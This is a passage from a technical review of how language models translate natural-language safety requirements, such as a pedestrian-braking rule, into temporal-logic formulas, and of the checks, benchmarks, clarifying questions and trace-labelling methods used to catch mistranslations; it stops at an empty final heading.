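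A well-formed formula can still be useless, so another program checks for contradictions, which no trace satisfies, and tautologies, which every trace satisfies. Suppose the model mistakenly uses *brake* for both propositions and writes $G(\text{brake} \rightarrow F\ \text{brake})$. The program rejects this formula because "eventually" includes the present moment, so every trace satisfies it. But the program doesn't reject $G(\text{near} \rightarrow (\text{brake} \wedge \neg\text{brake}))$. No trace in which a pedestrian is ever near can satisfy this formula, but traces without pedestrians satisfy it vacuously, so it is not a contradiction.

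Adding a requirement that the situation does arise exposes such a conflict. Andresel and colleagues tried this with "every request must be granted", "requests will not be granted" and "some request will be made". LTLGuard found that no trace satisfies all three, but rewording the second sentence caused errors. It translated "no request shall be granted" into a formula meaning that there are no requests, so it reported a conflict for the wrong reason. When the wording was "requests are never granted", one version of the system translated each sentence correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and", which hides the conflict.

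If a formula fails a check, the system tries to repair it. LTLGuard sends the error message back to the model. NeuroNL2LTL makes small edits, such as adding a missing bracket, and uses a separate neural network for harder cases. NeuroNL2LTL got 87% of the outputs that needed repair to pass the checks, but only 18.4% of the repaired formulas were correct, compared with 29.1% of those that needed no repair. Repair stops once a formula passes the checks, whether or not it still matches the original sentence.

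Quansah and Bonnah also used the checks during training, rewarding the model for formulas that passed. Removing this reward lowered the share of correct formulas from 27.8% to 18.2%. They describe the reward as the component that contributed most, though by their figures the intermediate language contributed slightly more.

### How a well-formed formula can be wrong

None of these steps compares the formula with what the author of the sentence meant. Here are three possible translations of the braking requirement, with $p$ for *near* and $b$ for *brake*:

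$$A:\ G\,(p \rightarrow F_{[0,1.1]}\ b) \qquad B:\ p \rightarrow F_{[0,1.1]}\ b \qquad C:\ F_{[0,1.1]}\,(p \rightarrow b)$$

Formula A is correct. B lacks the outer "always", so it applies only to a pedestrian who is near when the recording starts. C requires only that, at some moment in the first 1.1 seconds, either nobody is near or the brake command is on.

| What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
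| Nobody is near at the start, a pedestrian comes within 30 m after 20 s, and the command never comes on | Violated | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| A pedestrian is near at the start and leaves the car's path after 0.5 s, and the command never comes on | Violated | Violated | Satisfied |
| A pedestrian is near from the start and stays there, and the command never comes on | Violated | Violated | Violated |

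The trace in the top row violates A but satisfies B and C, and the trace in the middle row violates A and B but satisfies C. Every trace that satisfies A also satisfies B, and every trace that satisfies B also satisfies C, so the formulas get weaker from left to right. All three are well-formed, and each has some traces that satisfy it and some that violate it, so they would all pass the checks.

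A formula that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strong. When a formula is too strong, the verifier produces a counterexample, and an engineer who examines it may notice the mistake, but when the formula is too weak, verification succeeds and nobody has a reason to check. For example, a brake that never works satisfies B on every drive that starts with an empty road ahead.

Trained models make these mistakes. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs*, give the example of a sentence that begins "Whenever signal $z_2$ falls below −0.5 or exceeds 0.5". A model they had trained for this task began the formula with $F_{[0,500]}$ instead of $G_{[0,500]}$. As with C, the resulting formula is satisfied if the condition is absent at just one moment. Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of their system's wrong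 formulas that had passed every check. In 41 of them an operator covered the wrong part of the formula, and in 28 the model had confused "until" with a related operator.

Translations can also get the direction of an "if" wrong. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allows a manual override except under two special conditions. Many of the formulas permitted the override if neither condition was present but didn't forbid it when one was, which is the only case the requirement was supposed to restrict. Only about 5 of the 30 translations were correct. A brake engineer who wrote "the driver can override the brake except when a pedestrian is near" could get a formula that still allows the override when a pedestrian is near.

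### From synthetic sentences to general-purpose models

Training a translator takes many sentences paired with correct formulas, and few such pairs are public. He, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) generated their own for *DeepSTL*. They collected about 130 STL specifications from scientific papers and industrial documents and counted how often each operator and each form of formula occurred. They then generated random formulas with similar frequencies and used rules to turn each one into English. This produced 120,000 pairs, but the sentences used only 265 different English words, apart from signal names.

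A neural network trained on these pairs mostly learned the kind of English the generator produced. It got 99% of the symbols right on new sentences from the same generator, but only 71% on 14 requirements from the literature, even though the researchers had chosen clearly worded requirements whose form the generator supported.

Fang and colleagues tried to make the sentences more varied. Six domain experts wrote 120 pairs of sentences and formulas about autonomous driving, robotics and electronics, and GPT-4 wrote new pairs modelled on a varied selection of them. Software discarded invalid formulas and near-copies, and seven trained annotators spent two months checking the rest. The resulting 16,000 pairs contain almost 5,000 different words.

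Their system, Knowledge-Guided STL Transformation (KGST), works in two stages. A version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, trained on these pairs, drafts a formula. GPT-4 then revises the draft using the five most similar stored pairs. Five students who knew STL judged a random sample of 100 test items and rated 62.4% of KGST's formulas correct, compared with 53.0% for GPT-4 alone and 51.2% when GPT-4 criticised and revised its own formulas without any examples. The difference between the two GPT-4 results is too small to mean much in such a sample, but it gives no reason to think that a model can find its own mistakes simply by reviewing its work.

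LTLGuard uses stored examples and checks, and needs no training. On 70 sentences chosen by the researchers, its best version raised Qwen's share of correct formulas from 68.5% to 78.6%, and Phi-3's from 24% to 64%. The researchers also used a harder set of 36 sentences from nl2spec, a tool in which users correct the translation interactively. LTLGuard with Qwen translated 75% of these correctly, but 15 of the 36 had the same structure as examples in its store. With those examples removed, the score fell to 50%, or 64% if other plausible readings of ambiguous sentences were also accepted. The researchers could not work out what one garbled test sentence meant, even with the reference formula.

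NeuroNL2LTL had the hardest test. Its data contain about 219,000 pairs from 13 fields, including medical devices and aerospace, and some formulas have operators nested more than 12 levels deep. Quansah and Bonnah report that 28% of the formulas it produces are equivalent to the reference and that 86% are "verified satisfiable". The 86% includes only formulas that are also well-formed and not tautologies.

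Subtracting one figure from the other shows that about 58% of all outputs pass every check but are wrong. A separate error count in the same paper implies about 52%. By either count, roughly two out of three formulas that pass the checks are wrong. General-purpose models from 2024 did worse, with 13 to 15% correct when the prompt included five examples. They often used propositions that were not in the glossary.

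Newcomb and Ochoa got much better results. They gave six general-purpose models 15 requirements from seven real requirements documents, with two worked examples in the prompt and no further training. Each model translated each requirement five times in separate sessions, and the researchers assessed all 450 formulas by hand. About three quarters were correct. GPT 5.2 did best with 83%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 81%, a difference of one or two formulas out of 75. The smaller GPT 5-mini came last with 63%.

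The difficulty of a requirement depended more on its structure than on its length. The researchers had rated a requirement to keep retrying a failed connection until one of several things happens as hard, but all 30 translations of it were correct. Only about 8 of 30 were correct for the short requirement that the user who started a call may talk while everyone else may only listen. Many formulas covered only the talker or only the listeners.

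The hand assessment may have been lenient. For the easiest requirement, the researchers accepted every formula, and the one they print has no outer "always". That formula has the same fault as B unless the requirement concerns only the first moment of a run.

### What the scores measure

These studies measure success in different ways, and for each measure there is a wrong translation of the braking requirement that would score well.

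| Measure | What counts as success | A wrong translation that scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | The formula obeys the grammar | $p \rightarrow F_{[0,1.1]}\ b$ |
| Satisfiable and non-trivial | Some traces satisfy it and others violate it | $F_{[0,1.1]}\,(p \rightarrow b)$ |
| Matching symbols | It has the same symbols as the reference in the same positions | $G\,(p \rightarrow G_{[0,1.1]}\ b)$ |
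| Same answer on repeated runs | Separate runs give the same formula | $p \rightarrow F_{[0,1.1]}\ b$, five times in a row |
| Semantically equivalent | Exactly the same traces satisfy it and the reference | Any formula equivalent to a mistaken reference |

Counting matching symbols, which He and colleagues call "formula accuracy", is the least informative measure. KGST's score of 0.56 is the average share of matching symbols, not the share of correct formulas. The wrong formula in the table requires the command to be on for the whole 1.1 seconds, starting immediately, yet it matches the reference in 11 of 12 symbols. The formula $G\,(\neg F_{[0,1.1]}\ b \rightarrow \neg p)$ means the same as the reference but matches it in only the first two positions, because all the later symbols have moved.

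Semantic equivalence avoids this problem. To compare $\varphi$ with $\psi$, a program checks that no trace satisfies $\varphi \wedge \neg\psi$ and that none satisfies $\neg\varphi \wedge \psi$. Equivalence is still a strict test for an ambiguous sentence, because it accepts only the reading expressed by the reference formula.

A high score on one measure is poor evidence of a high score on another. Adding a description of the grammar to LTLGuard's prompt raised the share of Phi-3's formulas that were well-formed from 91% to 93%, but the share that were correct fell from 64% to 36%.

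Newcomb and Ochoa measure consistency as the share of pairs of runs that agree. If $n$ runs produce several different formulas and formula $k$ occurs $n_k$ times, the score is

$$C = \frac{\sum_k n_k\,(n_k - 1)}{n\,(n-1)}.$$

The consistency score is the share of ordered pairs of runs that give the same formula. Five runs that give one formula three times and another twice score $(6+2)/20 = 0.4$. GPT 5.2, the most accurate model, was the least consistent, with an average of 0.37. It often expressed the same meaning with different formulas, which the score counts as disagreement. A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 1.

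Scores also rise when a model gets several attempts. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, estimated from $n$ attempts of which $c$ were correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If two of five formulas are correct, pass@1 is 0.4, pass@3 is 0.9 and pass@5 is 1. Four of the six models reached 0.93 on pass@5, including a Llama model that an organisation can run on its own computers. But somebody has to pick out the correct formula, and a domain expert who can't read LTL can't do that from the formulas alone. Newcomb and Ochoa consider pass@1 the most relevant figure for industry for much the same reason.

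Some researchers use another language model to judge the translations. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), a paper on a logic of what groups of agents can achieve, argues that equivalence to a reference translation is the wrong test when a faithful translation may name its propositions differently. A judge model can accept different names, but it may also accept the same plausible mistakes that the translator makes, such as a reversed "if".

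Specifications can also be tested on examples. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models specify 164 small programs and checked whether each specification accepted correct results and rejected wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on only 28%. The test also required a model to prove that the specification accepts each correct result, which was often the obstacle. Even for specifications written by specialists, Gemini 3 Pro Preview completed these proofs for only 30% of the problems. Testing on examples should suit temporal logic better, because a program can evaluate an STL formula on a recorded trace without a proof.

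### Who wrote the test sentences

The scores also depend on the sentences and on the age of the models.

| Work | Model | Origin of the test sentences | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Small network trained from scratch | Rules applied to random formulas, plus 14 published requirements | 99% and 71% of symbols |
| Fang and colleagues | Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) with GPT-4 | GPT-4, checked by people | 62% judged correct |
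| Andresel and colleagues | Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters) | 70 sentences chosen by the researchers | 79% equivalent |
| Quansah and Bonnah | Flan-T5 (3 billion parameters) | Large collection covering 13 fields | 28% equivalent |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | GPT 5.2 | 15 requirements from real documents | 83% judged correct |

None of these models came out in 2026, and four of the five systems rely on small or older ones. A score of 28% from a model with three billion parameters is weak evidence about what the best current models can do. Newcomb and Ochoa's newest models date from late 2025, so their results are probably closest to what an expert would get today. But their 15 requirements are too few to show how often a model would fail on a different set.

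Sentences that a program derives from formulas are easier to translate back into logic than sentences that people write. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) describes a procedure that replaces each operator with a fixed phrase, such as "always $\varphi$ holds", so the structure of the formula is visible in the English.

Only 35% of the published real-world requirements that He and colleagues collected were clear enough to formalise directly. Another 33% needed an expert to supply background knowledge, and the remaining 32% lacked information that someone would have to find in a diagram or ask about. One requirement is that a vehicle stay in its lane "if this is possible with the actuators it is equipped with". Its formula contains a limit on a measured quantity that is missing from the sentence, so no translator could produce the formula from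 the sentence alone.

*A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) reports that Req2Spec, a language-processing tool, correctly formalised 71% of 222 automotive requirements at Bosch. This sample of real requirements is far larger than Newcomb and Ochoa's, but someone would have had to find and correct the other 64.

The benchmarks in the table also leave out most of what makes a tolerance hard to write. LTL can express a deadline only as a count of steps. The STL sentences do contain deadlines and thresholds, but many are about signals with names like $z_1$, which give no basis for judging a number implausible. Neither logic can express a probability. These scores therefore don't show whether a model can translate "the car may hit a pedestrian in at most one encounter in a million", or whether it would detect the omission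 if the author left out "encounter".

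## Asking the expert about what the text leaves open

Even a perfect translator could get the braking requirement wrong, because the sentence leaves out decisions that the formula needs. It gives a distance and a deadline, but not whether the car must still brake if the pedestrian steps back after half a second, or how long the brake command must stay on. A translator must guess or ask someone who knows. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify AI agents, concludes that translation by language models makes formal specification easier but creates "a semantic gap that remains unclosed".

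### One sentence, several formulas

A brake engineer can answer the questions in this table without knowing any logic, and each answer leads to a different formula.

| Question | Answer | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian comes near and steps back after half a second. Must the car still brake? | Yes | $G\,(\text{near} \rightarrow F_{[0,1.1]}\ \text{brake})$ |
| | No, only if they stay | $G\,(G_{[0,1.1]}\ \text{near} \rightarrow F_{[0,1.1]}\ \text{brake})$ |
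| How long must the command stay on? | At least 2 seconds | $G\,(\text{near} \rightarrow F_{[0,1.1]}\ G_{[0,2]}\ \text{brake})$ |
| | Until the car has stopped | $G\,(\text{near} \rightarrow F_{[0,1.1]}\,(\text{brake}\ U\ \text{stopped}))$ |
| | Until nobody is near | $G\,(\text{near} \rightarrow F_{[0,1.1]}\,(\text{brake}\ W\ \neg\text{near}))$ |
| Nobody is near. May the automatic brake come on? | No | Add $G\,(\neg\text{near} \rightarrow \neg\text{brake})$ |

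Answering "no" to the question about stepping back avoids a needless emergency stop in front of the car behind. But if a child steps off the kerb and back once a second, the child is never near for 1.1 seconds continuously, so the resulting formula never requires the car to brake. The formula is also equivalent to $G\,F_{[0,1.1]}\,(\text{near} \rightarrow \text{brake})$, which is mistranslation C from the comparison of one-pass translations with an outer "always" added. A benchmark whose reference formula is based on the answer "yes" would mark it wrong, even if it was what the engineers meant.

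The answers also affect each other. If the command must stay on "until nobody is near", the formula allows the car not to brake for a pedestrian who leaves after half a second, because the "until" condition is met before the brake comes on. The engineer's answer therefore also decides this case, which nobody asked about. An engineer who wants the car to brake anyway needs $\text{brake} \wedge (\text{brake}\ W\ \neg\text{near})$ inside the brackets.

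Banning the brake when nobody is near has a worse effect in combination with the original formula, because it removes the 1.1-second allowance. If a pedestrian leaves before the brake command comes on, one formula requires braking and the other forbids it. The controller can't predict when people will leave, so it can satisfy both formulas only by braking the instant someone comes near.

Practitioners disagree about what such sentences mean. For *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (2021), Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues surveyed 104 practitioners, most of them in Germany, about 12 sentences with "if", "when", "while" or "after". Four sentences described an automatic car door, four came from aerospace documents and four were about abstract events. The respondents disagreed on whether the condition was only sufficient for the response or also necessary. In the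 brake example, this is the question of whether the brake may come on when nobody is near. Knowing the system did not make their readings more consistent, so a domain expert's reading may differ from a colleague's.

The guidelines also differ. As Fischbach and colleagues note, Alistair Mavin and colleagues recommend reading a conditional as "if and only if", whereas FRET's formulas require nothing when the condition is false. Even writing "only if" in logic takes care. For the brake, the formula that Fischbach and colleagues propose for a necessary condition would be $G\,(\neg\text{near} \rightarrow \neg F\ \text{brake})$. Taken literally, it forbids braking for the rest of the drive once the road is empty for a moment.

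### What happens when nobody asks

A language model that doesn't ask the expert makes these decisions itself. Mauricio Castillo-Effen, who compared people and AI agents on drone design, began by doubting whether requirements contain the information needed to formalise them. He treated formalisation as a design process in which people gradually reduce their uncertainty, and he looked at whether agents could do the same.

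The agents fixed details too early, lost track of context and let their terms drift. In the brake example, an agent might write a hold time of 2 seconds that nobody had chosen, later ignore the engineers' decision that people on the pavement don't count, or start using *near* for anyone the detector reports. Castillo-Effen calls the resulting documents "specifictions" because they look like specifications but can't serve as them.

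He concludes that autonomous agents can't reliably take over formalisation without human oversight and some way of showing what is still uncertain. Chechik and colleagues' published summary of these preliminary results doesn't give the number of participants or how often each failure occurred, so it shows what can go wrong but not how likely it is.

### Correcting a translation piece by piece

One way to involve the user is to show how the model translated each part of the sentence. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) has a language model split a sentence into fragments, translate each into LTL, and then write the whole formula. The tool runs the model several times, displays the most frequent translation of each fragment with a confidence score, and offers the others in a menu. The user can edit, add or delete fragments and their translations, and the model then translates the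 sentence again with the corrections in its prompt.

To test the tool, the researchers asked five specialists for sentences that would be hard to translate and the formulas they intended. The specialists supplied 36 sentences with propositions named *a* to *e*, and at least nine were ambiguous. One was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps". The specialist who wrote it meant that *b* must hold now or at the next step, $G\,(a \rightarrow (b \vee X\,b))$. The tool produced $G\,(a \rightarrow X\,X\,b)$, which requires *b* exactly two steps later. Many readers would choose a third meaning, that *b* must hold at both of the next two steps.

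OpenAI's Codex, the better of the two models tested, translated 16 of the 36 sentences (44%) correctly on the first attempt. After at most three rounds of corrections, 31 (86%) were correct. The 15 repaired translations took 1.86 rounds on average.

The researchers made the corrections themselves, as specialists who already knew which formula each author wanted, so the 86% doesn't measure how many translations a domain expert could repair. In the "next two steps" example, the user had to replace one piece with `b | X b`, and a brake engineer who could write that would have little need for the tool.

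Some of the repairs corrected mistranslations rather than ambiguities. The tool translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as $G\,(a \wedge b)$, which for the brake would require a pedestrian to be near at every moment. A better model would avoid this error, but it still could not determine which meaning of "in the next two steps" the author had in mind.

Specialists can also fail to write what they mean. One of the five sentences that the researchers could not repair requires *a* to hold at all times, except for lapses of up to two steps. The formula its author supplied is equivalent to $F\,(a \wedge X\,a)$, which requires only that *a* hold twice in a row at some point.

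### Finding the gaps before translating

Another approach is to look for gaps in the English and ask about them before writing a formula. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an interactive successor to their translator KGST, distinguishes vague requirements from ambiguous ones. A vague requirement lacks a time ("soon"), a number ("speed is high") or a logical connection ("speed > 50, brake activates") that STL needs. An ambiguous one has at least two plausible readings, for example because "it" could refer to either of two signals.

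ClarifySTL deals with vagueness first. Its detector, a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, classifies the sentence, and GPT-4o prompts the user for whatever is missing. GPT-4o then rewrites the sentence to include the answer. The detector checks the new version, and the process repeats until it finds nothing more to clarify.

A second detector then looks for ambiguity. If it finds any, GPT-4o translates the sentence into STL several times, with settings that encourage variety. It turns each formula back into English and compares these paraphrases with the original. The points where they differ become questions for the user. For the braking requirement, one paraphrase might include "even if the pedestrian has left by then" and another "if the pedestrian is still there".

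GPT-4o asked better questions when it compared English paraphrases than when it compared the formulas directly. Three judges who knew STL rated a question correct if it identified the ambiguous part of the sentence. By that standard, 94.6% of the questions were correct when GPT-4o compared paraphrases, 67.1% when it compared formulas, and 45.6% when it had only example questions to go by. Good questions also save time. On one data set, users needed an average of 3.7 rounds per requirement with the special method of asking about vagueness, and 6.5 with ordinary prompting.

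The detectors did much better than general-purpose models on this task:

| Who looked for the gaps | Vagueness: correct | Ambiguity: correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 55% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67% | 54% |
| Three computer science students with basic STL training | 79% | 72% |
| ClarifySTL's detectors | 91% | 93% |

The comparison favours the detectors, because they were trained on sentences that GPT-4o had made vague or ambiguous in the same way as the test sentences. The general-purpose models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

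On the two translation benchmarks, ClarifySTL's formulas matched 67% and 71% of the reference symbols, compared with 53% and 57% for KGST, which translates without clarifying questions. Fang and colleagues also generated test traces and checked whether each formula gave the same verdict as the reference. The verdicts matched on 83% and 85% of traces for ClarifySTL, and on 70% and 74% for KGST.

They conclude that interactive methods outperform direct translation, but their results for general-purpose models are mixed. When five such models asked questions without the special detectors, all five improved by about 4 to 6 points on one benchmark but got worse by about 1 to 3 points on the other. An unnecessary or poorly chosen question can do harm because the user's answer changes a sentence that may have been fine.

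Ten graduate students and researchers with at least three years' experience of STL answered the questions. Formulas based on different people's answers to the same questions matched 87% of the time, which suggests that the questions were clear. This agreement can't show that the formulas captured what an author meant, because a program or GPT-4 had written most of the sentences and the participants were answering on behalf of others.

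An answer can still get lost on its way into the formula, as the main example in the ClarifySTL paper shows. The requirement is that during seconds 10 to 150, if signal $x_1$ exceeds 0.2, then $x_2$ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks by how much, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds start, and the user answers that they start when $x_1$ first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

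$$F_{[10,150]}\,(x_1 > 0.2) \rightarrow G_{[0,30]}\,(x_2 < 0.5).$$

Here the 30 seconds start at the beginning of the run. If $x_1$ first exceeds 0.2 after 100 seconds, the formula restricts $x_2$ during the first 30 seconds and not afterwards. Nesting the operators, as in $G_{[10,150]}\,(x_1 > 0.2 \rightarrow G_{[0,30]}\,(x_2 < 0.5))$, would start the 30 seconds when $x_1$ exceeds 0.2, but would also restart them at every moment when $x_1$ is above 0.2. The formula also changes the meaning of 0.5. The user was asked about a decrease, but the formula requires $x_2$ to stay below 0.5, which a signal can do without ever decreasing.

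ClarifySTL would probably not ask how long the brake must stay on. The braking requirement has a distance, a deadline and a clear "when", which is all the formula needs. The second detector might flag the sentence, but if every trial translation contained $F_{[0,1.1]}\ \text{brake}$, the paraphrases would give no reason to ask about the hold time. The system looks for information that STL needs, and only someone thinking about cars would notice that the hold time is missing.

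### When the answers are perfect

In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) tested how much questions help when the answers are always right. Real users are less reliable, because they forget things and change their minds. The test used 189 small programming tasks. For each one, a model had to specify the program in Lean, a language for writing mathematics and programs that a computer can check. The specification had to compile, accept correct results and reject wrong ones.

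Before the model wrote any Lean, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could ask up to three or up to ten questions about the task. A second copy of Sonnet 4.6, rather than a person, answered as the developer, with the reference specification and the tests in its prompt. It replied in at most three sentences and could not share code. The questioning model then wrote a fuller English description for the model that wrote the Lean.

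| Model that wrote the Lean | Correct without questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |

None of these changes is statistically significant at the 5% level. The clearest change came when GPT-5.6 could ask up to three questions. It solved 24 tasks it had failed before and failed 12 it had solved before. If questions made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6.5% of the time. None of the four models solved more tasks when the limit rose from three questions to ten, although the average number of questions asked rose from about 2.6 to about 7.

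Even in the best case, a third of the specifications failed, although the simulated developer had the complete answer. Most of the failures occurred in the postconditions, which describe what the program's result must be. When Sonnet 4.6 wrote the Lean, the number of specifications that compiled fell from 162 without questions to 147 with up to three, while the share of compiled specifications that were correct rose from 70% to 74%. These results fit the explanation that the longer descriptions contained useful information that the model failed to express in Lean, though Allaham and colleagues caution that the two percentages cover different sets of tasks.

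Asking questions sometimes improved the results without revealing what anyone wanted. In a task about the longest common beginning of two lists, the questioning model produced the question "How many conjuncts should the postcondition have, and what is each one?" The simulated developer's answer listed all five conjuncts (conditions joined by "and") from the reference, and the new specification passed. The checking program had been unable to decide some of the old specification's tests, but that did not show the old specification was wrong.

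Averaging two whole numbers did involve a real decision. The specification written without questions allowed either 0 or 1 as the average of 1 and 0. The questioning model generated a question about whether the specification should use a range or an exact division, and the answer led to a formula that allows only 0. Anyone who needed the program could have made that decision if asked, "Should the average of 1 and 0 be 0 or 1?"

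### Questions an expert can answer

The question about the average works because it describes a specific case, offers answers in ordinary words, and leads to a different formula for each answer. In their survey, Fischbach and colleagues similarly asked, for each sentence, what happens if the condition does not occur and when the response occurs. Respondents chose from a short list of answers, and the researchers assigned each choice to a part of a formula without showing the respondents any logic.

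The table rewrites three questions about logic in this way for the brake.

| Question a specialist might ask | Question for a brake engineer |
|---|---|
| Is *near* a sufficient condition or also a necessary one? | Nobody is within 30 m. May the automatic brake come on? |
| Is the "until" strong or weak? | The car has stopped with the brake on, and the pedestrian is still standing in front of it when the recording ends. Is that acceptable? |
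| Does the two-second interval belong inside the "eventually"? | The pedestrian appears and the command comes on 0.8 seconds later. Must it stay on until 2 seconds after they appeared, or until 2.8 seconds? |

A program can find cases to ask the expert about by searching for a trace that satisfies one candidate formula and violates another, and some methods rely entirely on questions about example traces. The questions still need careful wording. ClarifySTL's question about how much $x_2$ should decrease would have been safer if it had offered two choices, "fall by 0.5" and "fall below 0.5".

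The list should also include "it doesn't matter" and "I don't know". "It doesn't matter" tells the specialist to leave the formula weaker, while "I don't know" means someone has to run a test or ask a colleague. The simulated developer in the Lean experiment could look up nearly everything, so its answers give little idea of how often a real expert would need either option. Allaham and colleagues suggest hiding parts of the reference from the simulated developer, or making some of its answers uncertain or inconsistent, before trying the method with people.

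Answers affect each other, so the expert also needs to be told what each new answer implies. For example, an engineer might say that the car must brake even for someone who steps back, and then that it must never brake when nobody is near. Keeping both answers means giving up the 1.1 seconds, so the next question should be which answer to change.

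## Learning a specification from behaviour the expert accepts or rejects

A brake engineer who can't read a formula can usually still tell from a recording of a test drive whether the car behaved acceptably. Methods that ask clarifying questions use these judgements to settle what a sentence means, but other methods build the whole formula from them. The expert labels traces as acceptable or unacceptable, and a program searches for a formula that every acceptable trace satisfies and every unacceptable one violates.

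### Two kinds of question

A program that learns this way can ask a person two kinds of question. In a membership query, it asks whether a given trace is acceptable. In an equivalence query, it asks whether a proposed formula is exactly right and, if not, for a trace on which the formula gives the wrong verdict.

Domain experts can answer membership queries about their own field, but equivalence queries require enough logic that anyone who can answer them could probably have written the formula. If the program proposes $G\,(\text{near} \rightarrow F\ \text{brake})$, a brake engineer can answer correctly only by reading the formula, noticing that it allows the brake command to come an hour late, and describing a run in which that happens.

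*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) therefore does not use equivalence queries. The program constructs the traces, and the user only has to label them, with the option of answering some questions in ordinary language.

### How a few labels single out a formula

The program lists all formulas up to a certain size, measured by the number of operators and propositions, and discards those that disagree with the labels so far. The remaining formulas are called the version space. The program takes one of the smallest as its working hypothesis and picks another as a rival. It then looks for a trace that satisfies one and violates the other, and shows this trace to the user. The user's label rules out one of the two formulas. If no such trace exists, the two formulas mean the same thing, and the program discards the rival without asking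 the user.

To find a separating trace, the program first tries up to 5,000 short ones. If none works, it builds longer traces step by step, tracking what each formula still requires, until the two formulas give different verdicts.

Suppose four formulas are left for the brake, and traces have one entry per second.

| Formula | Size | – | near; brake | near; –; brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F\ \text{brake}$ | 2 | Violated | Satisfied | Satisfied |
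| $G\,(\text{near} \rightarrow \text{brake})$ | 4 | Satisfied | Violated | Violated |
| $G\,(\text{near} \rightarrow F\ \text{brake})$ | 5 | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| $G\,(\text{near} \rightarrow (\text{brake} \vee X\,\text{brake}))$ | 7 | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |
| **The engineer's label** | | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

The program starts by comparing $F\ \text{brake}$ with the next formula. It shows the engineer a trace with an empty road and no braking, which violates $F\ \text{brake}$ but satisfies the other formula. The engineer accepts the trace, so the program eliminates $F\ \text{brake}$. The engineer then accepts a brake command that comes one second after the pedestrian appears, which eliminates the formula that requires instant braking. Finally, the engineer rejects a delay of two seconds, leaving only the formula that allows one second.

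This works for long lists too, because one label can eliminate many formulas. If every label halved the list, 22 labels would reduce five million formulas to about one. The worst case takes far more labels, because each label may eliminate only one formula and any others with the same meaning.

### The robot that picks things up

Roy and Huang illustrate the method with a robot that picks up and delivers objects. After every pickup there must be a delivery at some later moment, with no other pickup in between:

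$$G\,\big(\text{pickup} \rightarrow X\,(\neg\text{pickup}\ U\ \text{deliver})\big).$$

A program acting as the user first labels two runs. It accepts the one in which a pickup is followed by a delivery and rejects the one in which both happen at the same moment.

The program then asks for a hint. It can ask whether something happens that shouldn't, whether something required is missing, whether events come in the wrong order, whether a task is left unfinished, and whether something happens too often or too rarely. After a "yes" it asks for details. Here the user says the object should be delivered after a pickup. This becomes $G\,(\text{pickup} \rightarrow F\ \text{deliver})$, and the program searches first among the formulas that fit it.

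The hint is looser than the user's words. "Eventually" includes the present moment, so the hint would allow the simultaneous pickup and delivery that the user has just rejected. This is not a problem, because a hint only has to hold in every acceptable run, and the remaining constraints come from the labels.

Later, the working hypothesis is $G\,(\text{pickup} \rightarrow F\,X\ \text{deliver})$, which requires a later delivery but allows a second pickup before it, and the rival is the correct formula. The program shows a run with two pickups followed by one delivery. The user rejects it, which rules out the hypothesis. The search ends after 16 labels, including the first two, compared with 20 without the hint.

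### What the experiments measured

Roy and Huang tested 36 target formulas, running each five times. Twenty were about arbitrary sequences of events, and 16 were about four small simulated environments (an office, a taxi and two layouts with a locked door). When the program compared its hypothesis with every remaining rival, it found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 runs. After an initial sample of ten traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels for arbitrary sequences and 2.5 for the environments. The 2.5 is probably too low. Some environment runs used only five labels in total, so the ten initial traces presumably included repeats that didn't count as new labels.

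Correct hints saved 10% of the labels for arbitrary sequences and 16% in the environments, or about two labels per run. But the user has to answer up to five questions about the kind of problem, so hints may not save any effort. Incorrect hints did no harm when the program used them only to decide which rival formulas to try first. When it used them to exclude formulas, it found the target in only 54 to 74% of runs.

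A program that knew the target formula gave all the labels and hints, so the experiments measure how many correct answers the search needs, but not how often people would give them. Roy and Huang also assume that something else, such as a language model, has correctly translated each hint into logic. They leave a study with human users to future work.

The targets were small, with at most seven operators and propositions, and the program received the size of each target to within one. Searching up to size 9 took about 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory, because the list had grown to 31 million formulas. The brake formula in the table has size 7 only because its traces have one entry per second. With ten entries per second, a deadline of 1.1 seconds means "now, or at the next step, or at the one after that", and so on for 11 steps. The whole requirement then has size 37 in LTL, which is far too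 large for this search.

Learning in a simulated environment can also produce a specification that is wrong outside it. In 50 of the 80 environment runs, the program returned a formula that differs from the target but agrees with it on every behaviour possible in that environment. In the taxi environment, "the passenger is delivered" and "the passenger is picked up and then delivered" are equivalent, because nobody can be delivered without being picked up. This is harmless for a taxi. But if every pedestrian in a driving simulator is visible from 30 m, no label can distinguish "brake for pedestrians" from "brake for pedestrians who were visible from 30 m", even though the two differ on real roads.

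### One wrong label

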